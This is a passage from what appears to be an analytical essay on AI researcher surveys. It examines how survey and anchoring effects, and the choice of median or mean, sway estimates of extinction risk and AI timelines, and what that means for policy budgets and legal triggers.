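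Claims about a narrow majority don't hold up against a survey effect, and neither does the claim that concern about extinction doubled in a year. The statement "Most researchers see at least a 10% chance" was true in 2024 by one percentage point. Researchers' preferences about the pace of AI need similar care. In 2024, 34% said they would be most optimistic with faster global development over the next five years, and 34% said the same of slower development, so an effect of a single point could have put either side ahead. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%, which a campaigner could describe as nearly doubling and a sceptic as a rise of four percentage points.

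The median is also a bad number to use in a cost-benefit calculation. If a ministry spent $1 billion for each percentage point of risk, using ESPAI's median would raise its budget from $5 billion to $10 billion between the two editions. Using the mean would raise it from $16.2 billion to $18.3 billion. The choice between median and mean changes the budget more than a year of changing opinion does, so a calculation like this should at least use several figures and check whether the decision stays the same.

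Deadlines have the same weakness. A law that prepares for HLMI in 2042 would rely on a date that depends heavily on whether the survey asks for years or probabilities. A shift of a year or two from reactivity would matter less than that. A rule that takes effect once the median reaches 10% would be worse, because a few respondents could trigger it and a few others could reverse it a year later.

Growing agreement among respondents shouldn't reassure anyone either, at least until someone has tested for anchoring. Nor should small changes in LEAP, where everyone has answered before. RAND's review suggests tying reassessments to observable developments, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks or doing more than half of AI research. These are also hard to measure, but surveying people can't cause them.
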